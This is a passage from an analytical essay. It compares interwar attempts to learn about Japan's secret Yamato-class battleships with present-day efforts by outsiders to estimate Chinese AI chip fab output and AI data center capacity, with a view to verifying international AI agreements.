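The Americans could have chosen the last of these, so the locks made a reply harder but not impossible. Secrecy was supposed to delay it. Japan had taken about four years to go from the first studies of the 46 cm gun to a finished one, and the United States took three and a half years to build the *North Carolina*. If the Americans had learned of the gun in 1937 and started at once, they might have had an equivalent ship in 1942 or 1943, a year or two after the *Yamato*. If they had learned of it only when the *Yamato* entered service, they could hardly have had one before 1945.

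Japanese planners did not expect the secret to last. In 1938 and 1939 they began designing a successor with six 51 cm (20.1-inch) guns, because they assumed the Americans would discover the 46 cm gun and respond to it. They hoped to finish two of these ships in 1946 or 1947. The design was nearly complete in early 1941, when the navy set it aside to focus on aircraft carriers and cruisers.

Publicly, Japan gave a more general reason. The Japanese news agency Domei said secrecy about naval plans was "indispensable to a country with inferior naval strength" (Papers Past, *NAVY STRENGTH*). A weaker navy has reason to hide both how powerful its best ships are and how few of them it has.

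### The gun limit of 1937

The treaty limits on gun calibre and tonnage both rose in the late 1930s, and later writers often confuse the two increases. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, it is a common misconception that the treaty's automatic change in gun calibre also raised the tonnage limit.

The 14-inch gun limit in Article 4 of the 1936 treaty depended on Japan agreeing to it by 1 April 1937. Before the deadline, Britain planned to tell Japan that it had to decide whether to be the only power opposing the smaller gun. Britain also planned to ask Japan to treat the question as more political than technical, and to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause, according to a telegram in U.S. State Department file 500.A15A5/851a.

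Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937) that Japan had declined the proposed 14-inch gun limit on 27 March. In the same month, its navy ordered the *Yamato*, with guns more than four inches over that limit. By refusing openly, Japan truthfully told other governments that it would not be bound by the limit.

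The American government had said it would accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns if the other main naval powers did. In a 1937 message (U.S. State Department, *500.A15A5/883a*), it warned that Roosevelt "would deplore" going to 16 inches but might have to. The US Navy then gave the *North Carolina* nine 16-inch guns instead of the twelve 14-inch guns its designers had planned. Britain kept the 14-inch gun for the King George V class. Japan's secrecy had little to do with these choices, since its public refusal to accept the 14-inch limit was enough to raise it.

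### The notes of February 1938

The tonnage limit could not rise automatically. By early 1938 Britain, France and the United States had read the reports of Japanese ships of 43,000 to 46,000 tons, and on 5 February each delivered a note in Tokyo. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938) records Eden's description of the notes to the Commons two days later. Unless Japan gave "explicit assurances" that the reports were unfounded, the three governments would resume their liberty of action. The British wrote in their note, which ibiblio reproduces, that without such assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic".

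The other governments could not prove the rumour, but Japan now had to disprove it. If it told the truth, it would lose its lead. It could have lied, as Germany did about the *Bismarck*, and the three governments probably could not have exposed the lie for years. Instead, in its reply of 12 February, which Eden summarised in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515* (1938), Japan regretted that it could not give the information or assurances. It also declined to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns.

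There were two informal approaches afterwards. The Japanese Foreign Office hinted that it might provide information if someone asked unofficially, but Washington ignored the hint, according to Papers Past's *Arms Limitation*. The Japanese ambassador in London then went to the British Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The American chargé d'affaires there reported the conversation on 1 March (Johnson, in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*). The Foreign Office had asked for three things:

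- a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the treaty limits while the treaty lasted;
- figures for the maximum tonnage and gun calibre in each category;
- due warning if Japan changed its mind.

Britain was willing to give Japan similar information in return and to keep the figures out of print. The terms were generous, but Japan could not have met the first one honestly. The *Yamato* had been under construction at Kure for four months, and Mitsubishi was about to lay the keel of the *Musashi*. The British were not hopeful. They told the Americans privately that they "knew" the ambassador had reported to Tokyo, which may mean that they were reading his telegrams. Even if they were, it did not help them learn the size of the ships.

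### Acting without proof

The three governments could use Article 25, the escalator clause, only if there was an oversized Japanese ship, and none of them could show that there was one. At the meeting in London, the French said they had been unable to "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building such ships.

The American secretary of state recognised the difficulty. Hull (1938) wrote in *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, a telegram that Roosevelt marked "OK", that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". He argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. This pointed to Article 26, which covered "any change of circumstances" that affected a party's security. But according to the text that NavWeaps reproduces, Article 26 only let a party depart from its annual building programme, while Article 25 also mentions departures from the limits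 on size and guns. Hull seems to have read "depart" as covering both, which was a strained reading.

A few days later he still thought Article 26 was the safer ground, but he agreed to use Article 25 if the others preferred it (Hull, in *500.A15A5 Construction/133*). On 1 April Britain and the United States published their notices. The British explained that, since Japan would not deny the reports, they had to regard them as substantially correct. The British mentioned only tonnage, while the Americans also reserved the right to mount guns above 16 inches, according to The China Mail's *BIGGER BATTLESHIPS* (1938). France said that it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

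Japan did not answer the notices, according to the Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938). Domei reported that Japan would be compelled to build bigger ships if the Americans built any above 35,000 tons. Japan had laid the *Yamato*'s keel nearly five months earlier and the *Musashi*'s three days earlier.

### The tonnage limit of 1938

The Americans at first wanted no new limit, and in March Hull wrote that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of fixing one while the treaty lasted. The British and French disagreed, more because of Europe than Japan. At a meeting on 12 April the French warned that without a ceiling the continental navies would start building larger ships, and that this might spread to smaller classes. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the British navy, had to consider agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that would require Britain to announce a definite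 programme. He and his colleagues argued that any reasonable limit, "even a high one", was better than none (Kennedy, in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*).

Washington gave way on 3 May. It called 45,000 tons "the lowest figure we could accept" and said it would keep the 16-inch limit on guns (Hull, in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*). When the British asked for less, Hull replied that the alternative was complete freedom for everyone (Hull, in *500.A15A5 Construction/167*). He attributed the figure to a careful study of American needs, but it was also very close to the figures circulating for the Japanese ships, which probably influenced it.

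Britain, France and the United States signed the protocol on 30 June 1938, near the end of the three months of consultation under Article 25. It took effect the same day, and Italy joined on 2 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower limit and would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on 30 June.

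| | Gun calibre | Standard displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 14 to 16 inches | 35,000 to 45,000 tons |
| Date | 1 April 1937 | 30 June 1938 |
| What Japan did | openly refused the 14-inch limit | refused to say what it was building |
| How the limit rose | automatically, under Article 4 | notices under Article 25, then a new protocol |

Japan's silence allowed the United States, its main rival, to gain the right to build battleships 10,000 tons heavier without having to prove anything. A false declaration of 35,000 tons might have prevented this.

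But the secrecy also gave Japan its clearest success. In March the Americans had insisted on freedom to choose any gun, but in May, six months after Kure laid the keel of a ship designed for 18.1-inch guns, they again bound themselves to a 16-inch limit. Hull probably would not have offered that limit, or Roosevelt approved it, if they had known about the ship's guns.

### The Iowa and Montana classes

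The United States designed the Iowa class under the new limit. The ships had a standard displacement of 45,000 tons, nine 16-inch guns, a beam of 108 feet to fit the Panama Canal, and a speed of 33 knots. The South Dakota class, designed just before, had the same number and calibre of guns on 35,000 tons and made about 27 knots. Most of the additional 10,000 tons went into speed, and some went into longer, more powerful guns. Four Iowa-class ships entered service in 1943 and 1944.

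Using the extra weight for speed would have been an odd way to answer the *Yamato*. American designers planned the *Iowa*'s armour to resist 16-inch shells, and the *Yamato* fired larger ones. A speed of 33 knots would have helped the *Iowa* catch the *Yamato*, but it would still have had to fight it. The fast battleships proved very useful as escorts for aircraft carriers.

The Montana class came closer to what the Japanese had feared. Congress authorized five ships in 1940, after the war in Europe had effectively ended the treaty limits. They were to displace 60,500 tons and carry twelve 16-inch guns. With a beam of 121 feet, they were too wide for the existing Panama Canal locks, but in 1939 Congress had authorized a new set, 140 feet wide. So the Americans abandoned the constraint the Japanese plan relied on while their attaché in Tokyo was still reporting Japanese ships of little more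 than 40,000 tons.

They could also make up for smaller guns by mounting more of them. The heaviest American 16-inch shell weighed about 1,225 kilograms and the *Yamato*'s weighed 1,460, so the weight of one salvo from all guns would have been:

- *Iowa*: 9 × 1,225 ≈ 11,000 kg
- *Yamato*: 9 × 1,460 ≈ 13,100 kg
- *Montana*: 12 × 1,225 = 14,700 kg

Japan's secrecy did not stop the US Navy from designing the Montana class, which could have fought the *Yamato* on roughly equal terms, although each of the *Yamato*'s shells would have penetrated more armor. The Americans arrived at the design without knowing the *Yamato*'s characteristics. The Navy cancelled the class in July 1943, when it needed the steel and shipyards for carriers and other ships.

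### Did the American error matter?

Malcolm Muir's article *Rearming in a Vacuum* (1990), the main study of how American intelligence handled these ships, argues that ignorance led the US Navy to build to benchmarks that had little to do with the ships it might meet. The *Iowa*'s armour supports this view, as does the *North Carolina*'s required speed, which the General Board raised after one intercepted message about the *Nagato*. American designers evidently responded to facts about Japanese ships when they had them.

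The treaty ceiling, the canal and the guns already available, which had nothing to do with Japan, also settled much of the design of any American battleship. The *Montana* suggests that when these limits loosened, American ships grew anyway. Better intelligence would probably have changed the armour of the *Iowa* and perhaps the guns of the *Montana*, but whether it would have changed the number of ships is less clear.

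Pyke calls Muir's article excellent but thinks its focus on one technical question is very narrow. He judges American intelligence by what the United States needed to know for the long war of attrition it planned. The Americans assessed Japan's industry and strategic position accurately and concluded correctly that Japan could not win such a war. He thinks the errors about technology and tactics made the early defeats more shocking but were not their main cause. He also thinks underestimating Japan's air power did more damage than the mediocre assessments of its navy.

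The two historians are partly answering different questions. Muir is persuasive about how the Navy designed its ships, and Pyke about how the war went. The *Yamato* fired her main guns at enemy ships in only one action, off Samar in October 1944, when she helped to sink an escort carrier and two destroyers. American aircraft sank both her and the *Musashi*, and neither ship ever fought an American battleship.

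That outcome was partly luck, however. After the action off Samar, the *Iowa* and the *New Jersey* hurried south to cut off the Japanese force but missed it by a few hours. If they had arrived in time, American crews might have faced 18.1-inch shells in ships armoured against 16-inch ones. Even then, the surprise would have been incomplete, because the Pacific Fleet's intelligence staff had accepted the larger calibre that June.

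### Could a secret ship deter anyone?

A weapon can only deter a government that believes it exists and is dangerous. American officials believed the ships existed, but in early 1938 thought they were "largely for show". They also imagined the *Yamato* as smaller than it was, with guns like those on American ships, so secrecy did not create the extra fear that an unknown weapon can sometimes cause when a rival imagines the worst.

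Secrecy did lead the Americans to overestimate numbers, as in the attaché's report of eight capital ships in 1939. This could have made Washington more cautious, but Congress authorized more battleships the next year. A country that overestimates a rival's fleet tends to build a larger fleet itself, which Japan wanted to avoid.

The Japanese navy does not seem to have intended the ships as a deterrent. Its doctrine called for one decisive battle, in which a hidden advantage in range would have been worth more than a reputation. The navy could not easily have had both, because revealing the ships' beam and gun calibre to impress the Americans would also have given American designers the information they needed to respond.

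Japan would have lost the least by revealing the guns in the autumn of 1941, when the *Yamato* was running her trials and the Americans could not have matched her for about four years. Japan and the United States were still negotiating, but an announcement about two ships would probably not have changed American policy. The United States had twelve new battleships in service, under construction or on order in the *North Carolina*, *South Dakota* and *Iowa* classes, and its war plans relied on outproducing Japan over several years.

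## How much can outsiders tell about a chip factory?

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit onto round silicon wafers, which are then cut into pieces called dies. Outsiders can usually find a fab about as easily as interwar attachés could find a battleship yard, but they have much more trouble learning which chips it makes and how many of them work.

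China is the best place to see how much outsiders can tell, because its chipmakers have reasons to be discreet. In 2019 the United States began restricting sales of its technology to Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and also designs AI chips. In 2022 it extended the restrictions to the whole Chinese chip industry. Huawei's main chip manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker.

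### What makes a fab visible

A fab needs a clean room, a very large hall in which filters keep almost all dust out of the air. It also needs equipment to cool the air, purify water and supply gases, and a large, constant supply of electricity. A fab therefore takes up a lot of land and costs billions of dollars. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that one phase of a research complex in Dongguan, which insiders attribute to Huawei, will cost about $4.3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody could build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex.

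Outsiders can also trace the machines inside, because many come from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. That made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

These purchases show that somebody is equipping fabs, but not what the fabs will make. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean denser, more capable chips. The densest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it is not allowed to sell to China. But Patel and colleagues point out that an older ASML machine, which some Chinese fabs are still allowed to import, can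 print 7 nm-class chips too. An importer could use it to make ordinary chips or AI chips.

The dates of the purchases do not show much either, since Chinese companies ordered years' worth of machines before new export controls took effect. Imports may also become a weaker signal. China has reportedly begun mass-producing its own version of the older machines, according to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

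### The plants at Guanlan

In 2025 the *Financial Times*, using satellite pictures from Planet Labs, reported that Huawei was leading the development of three fabs at Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen in southern China. Construction began in 2022, and a picture from April 2025 shows three new plants, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. That is about as long as Japan's yards took to build the hull of a Yamato-class battleship. Anyone who could pay for satellite pictures could have followed the work at Guanlan.

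The newspaper relied on site visits and people close to the manufacturers to learn whose fabs these were, because the pictures could not show this. It reported that Huawei ran one plant itself and that two start-ups ran the others: SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory chips. Huawei denies links with the start-ups, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

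Company records do not settle who runs SiCarrier. The Chinese registry lists it as wholly owned by an investment company of the Shenzhen city government, according to the newsletter Sinocities, but the US Department of Commerce gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. The American listing is probably the better guide, since the city can own a firm that Huawei directs, but the alias alone does not prove that Huawei runs SiCarrier.

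The ownership of the plant that the newspaper called Huawei's own is also disputed. Tsai and Li cite sources who think it was probably SwaySure's. If they are right, the building may make memory rather than the 7 nm processors the newspaper described. Accounts of the same newspaper report also differ on whether the plant was working. According to heise, Huawei had put it into operation, while TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) puts full operation at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese machines. Both could be true if the plant had started a small first line.

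Guanlan is part of a larger group. Drawing on South Korean media, Tsai and Li count eleven fabs belonging to seven companies that industry insiders believe Huawei controls, though none of the seven publicly acknowledges a link. Including research sites would bring the total to about twenty, and some analysts think those sites also make small numbers of chips.

Outsiders disagree most about what these fabs can do. Tsai and Li list PXW, founded by a former Huawei executive, among the companies whose plants can reportedly make chips below 7 nm. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, describes PXW as a maker of older kinds of logic chips. Fabs for the two kinds of chip look much alike, and an owner can convert a production line without changing the building's exterior.

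### Taking the chips apart

Outsiders have learned about Chinese process nodes mainly by buying products that contain Chinese-made chips. TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, takes phones and computers apart to examine their chips. Such a laboratory opens the package, photographs the die and measures the spacing of its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Analysts can identify the node and the chip's manufacturer from the spacing and other details.

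In 2023 TechInsights examined the processor in Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and found evidence that SMIC had made it with a 7 nm process, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The result surprised many analysts because US controls were supposed to make such chips difficult to produce in China. SMIC had used American machines to make the processor, according to *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024).

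Teardowns have also corrected overestimates of Chinese fabs by identifying foreign-made parts, which an observer watching only the fabs would miss. When Huawei released a laptop with a new processor, some observers wondered whether SMIC had made another advance. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributes the chip to TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced chips. In October 2025 TechInsights reported that TSMC had also made the dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI chip. Other parts came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

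The Kirin 9030, the processor in a phone that Huawei launched in late 2025, shows that a single measurement can mislead. SMIC made it with N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm-class process. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that some of its wires are closer together than those in a chip from Intel's much newer 18A process, but this does not put SMIC level with Intel. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives N+3 a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its 2026 generation of AI chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the processor also remains well behind foreign chips in efficiency.

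A teardown reveals how a chip was made, but not how many the fab produced or threw away. It also requires someone outside to have the chip. A phone is in the shops on launch day, but AI chips go mostly to data centers, and a government that kept them for its own use could make samples very hard to get.

### How many chips?

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. They also mention reports that the fabs linked to Huawei could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, so estimates of China's total capacity are much less certain than the figures for SMIC suggest.

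Even a correct capacity figure would not give the number of AI chips, because SMIC uses the same process for phone processors and other products. Fifteen Chinese chip companies are competing for its 7 nm-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Financial accounts are too general to work out the number of AI chips from. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue was $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

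The published estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips vary widely:

| Year | Whose figure | What it covers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A figure in the press that Patel and colleagues reject | Ascend | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 910C only | about 300,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | all Ascend models | 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | all Ascend models | 800,000 |
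| 2026 | Patel and colleagues (forecast of September 2025) | 910C, with Chinese memory only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources | 910C only (planned) | about 600,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | all Ascend models | 1.5 million |

The Bloomberg figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which says Huawei planned to roughly double its 2025 output in 2026. Patel and colleagues' figure for the 910C alone in 2025 is more than twice Bloomberg's. Their total is almost the same as Epoch AI's, but the two may not be independent. The attachés in Tokyo also agreed closely in 1938, partly because they had read the same newspapers.

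Some of the spread comes from yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A chipmaker normally keeps its yields secret. A simple formula shows why they matter:

finished chips ≈ wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 of them fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. Suppose a fab processes 5,000 wafers a month for this chip, or 60,000 a year, which is about a ninth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2025. The two yields below are assumptions, not reported figures, and the calculation ignores losses in packaging:

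- at a yield of 20 percent: 60,000 × 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 480,000 chips
- at a yield of 50 percent: 60,000 × 80 × 0.50 ÷ 2 = 1,200,000 chips

An observer who somehow knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

Huawei can also change the result by redesigning the chip. Each of the two dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is only about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with area, so a process with a 20 percent yield on the 665 mm² dies would have a yield of about 38 percent on the 400 mm² dies. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give 54 working dies instead of 16. An outsider who noticed no change at the fab would miss a threefold increase in the number of working dies,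 though each would be 40 percent smaller.

A count of chips is also a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Ascends it expects in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022). That is less than 4 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of its estimate. The exact yield at SMIC therefore matters little for judging whether Huawei rivals Nvidia, though it would matter a great deal to an inspector who had to account for every chip.

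### The memory comes from somewhere else

An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the logic dies can process it. Most leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic dies. Other companies make HBM in other fabs, so an outsider with complete access to a logic fab still could not tell how many AI chips the fab's customer could assemble.

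Patel and colleagues think memory limited Huawei's output in 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B. Huawei also had dies from TSMC, which had made more than 2.9 million for it in violation of the export controls. But they expected only 805,000 finished chips, because there was not enough HBM for more.

Most of that memory was foreign. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect. Satellite images of SMIC's factories would not have shown these deliveries.

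Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 because they thought CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, could supply only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and that half will be a version that probably uses slower memory, designed for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. If Epoch AI is right, Patel and colleagues understood the shortage but did not foresee how Huawei would design around it.

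### What AI agreements would ask of fab monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Most of the proposals would start a record of each new chip at the fab, so that inspectors could follow it to a declared data center.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft treaty that would require monitoring of chip production, starting at fabrication and covering memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop at any plant where monitoring was not feasible, and the treaty's executive council could limit the number of AI chips made each year. The draft cites the 1922 Washington Treaty as a precedent because its parties exchanged inventories of their capital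 ships.

Different tasks need different evidence. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*:

- Satellites can help find new fabs, along with informants and other intelligence.
- Satellite images and electricity records can confirm that a fab has shut down.
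- Checking a limit on the number of chips, or a ban on certain designs, takes inspectors inside the plant, with cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees.
- If the agreement requires built-in controls on the chips, experts would have to study the designs and test randomly chosen finished chips.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange physical inspections of fabs within a year, given the political will, and they count fewer than twenty fabs that are necessary for AI chips. That is few enough for permanent teams of inspectors. Persuading the owners may be harder, since inspectors would see designs and yields that are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

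The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them. But one truck can carry thousands of AI chips, and the draft AI treaty acknowledges that it is difficult to tell a chip's function from the outside. It argues that an inspector could easily identify an AI chip by examining the chip itself, because current ones have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Huawei's use of slower memory suggests that HBM may not be a reliable sign.

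A dishonest owner could cheat by underreporting yield. In the example above, a fab that reported a yield of 20 percent but achieved 50 percent could pass off as scrap enough working dies for 720,000 chips a year, while still accounting for every wafer. The draft treaty would treat defective chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. This rule would close the gap only if it also covered dies that fail their tests before packaging, and the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex.

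The proposals also rely heavily on there being few suppliers. Tracking EUV machines would be a good way to follow the most advanced production, but SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips without them. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but tracking the equipment would become harder if China equipped its fabs with its own machines. Even so, they expect hidden data centers to defeat an agreement before hidden fabs do, because fabs are larger and easier to find.

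### A fab beside a battleship yard

| | Battleship yard | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Hard to hide, because few yards could build capital ships | Hard to hide, because of its size, cost and machines |
| Construction | Two to three years for a hull | About three years for the buildings at Guanlan |
| Owner | Known | Disputed for several Chinese plants |
| Product | One hull, which stays in place for years | Many small chips, which leave continuously and can change |
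| Quantity | Outsiders usually counted the ships correctly | Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four |
| Main hidden number | Draught: one foot changes the weight by about 4 percent | Yield: 50 percent instead of 20 gives 2.5 times as many chips |
| Parts from elsewhere | Turrets for the *Musashi* came from Kure by ship | Memory, and sometimes the logic dies |
| How outsiders learned the quality | From docks, wrecks and captured files, often years later | From teardowns, once the chip is on sale |

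The most important difference is that foreign officers could count battleships by counting hulls, while outsiders can easily count fabs but not the chips that an agreement would limit.

The money behind both battleships and chip factories can be hard to trace. Japan hid spending on the Yamato class by budgeting for fictitious destroyers, and Huawei's fabs, if industry insiders are right, are in the names of companies that mostly belong to city governments. The fab buildings stand in the open, without anything like the rope curtain at Nagasaki, because the production lines are already indoors.

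Outsiders can often buy a chip and examine it, a great advantage they did not have with battleships. TechInsights could measure SMIC's chips to within billionths of a metre because Huawei sold phones that contained them.

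## How much can outsiders tell about a large AI data center?

A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of chips, which use so much electricity and give off so much heat that much of the building's equipment has to stand outdoors. Outsiders can observe that equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and then how many chips it probably holds. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which also estimates Huawei's chip output.

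### From a news report to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts first hear of a site from company announcements, newspapers, social media or other databases, and then look for it in satellite pictures. In one case they had read only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched pictures of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, they came across two others, one owned by Amazon and one by Microsoft.

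From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. The analysts identify it by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but frequent enough to date the clearing of the land and the completion of the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the analysts buy commercial pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

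Outsiders also search local permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts count the units and calculate:

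IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The analysts calculate the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by a factor, usually 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

The number of chips follows from the IT power:

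chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. For this last step, the analysts need to know what kind of chip is inside, which no picture shows. If nobody has disclosed it, they assume the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier.

### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, has eight main buildings. Rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans, stand beside them. Epoch AI has six figures for the total power of one building, some from direct reports of power capacity and others calculated from the cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and Epoch settled on 147.

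The following calculation continues from there with Epoch AI's usual values. It assumes that the building holds Nvidia's B200 chips in the GB200 version, which Nvidia rates at up to 1,200 watts each and for which the overheads come to 1.74:

- 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power
- 105,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,300 chips
- 50,300 × 2.5 ≈ 126,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed)

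Eight such buildings would have about a million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 1,019,000 for the campus. Starting instead from 139 MW gives about 47,600 chips per building, and starting from 190 MW gives about 65,000. The evidence therefore allows estimates that differ by more than a third, even though the companies have disclosed a good deal about this site.

Epoch AI's cooling estimates have done well where its analysts could check them. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, while the water flow given in a permit works out to about 212 MW. Where they had another figure for comparison, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI expects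 an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

Errors can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because the figure was absurd for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a believable figure would have been harder to catch.

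### How many sites are on the list?

| Date | Sites covered | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| November 2026 | 96 | 45% |

The first figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the July figures from Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), and the September figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The list includes some sites still under construction.

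Epoch AI most recently estimated that its list of data centers covers 30 to 78 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (a 90 percent interval). It calculates this share by dividing the capacity it has found by the world total, which it estimates from chip sales. The difficulty of counting the chips that fabs produce therefore makes the share uncertain too.

The list covers the United States best, because many local governments there put permits online. In July, only three of the list's sixty largest sites were in China, according to Liang. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China. The two figures measure different things, but the list probably leaves out a good part of China's capacity.

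### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, northern China. The study is a useful test of how much outsiders can tell because the analysts had fewer documents than they have for data centers in the United States. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises it.

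Huawei had publicly announced the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The pictures show few cooling towers in the North zone, and none on one roof there. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, and so need more cooling. The analysts therefore concluded that these buildings probably hold no powerful AI chips. Counting buildings would have overestimated the campus's AI computing capacity.

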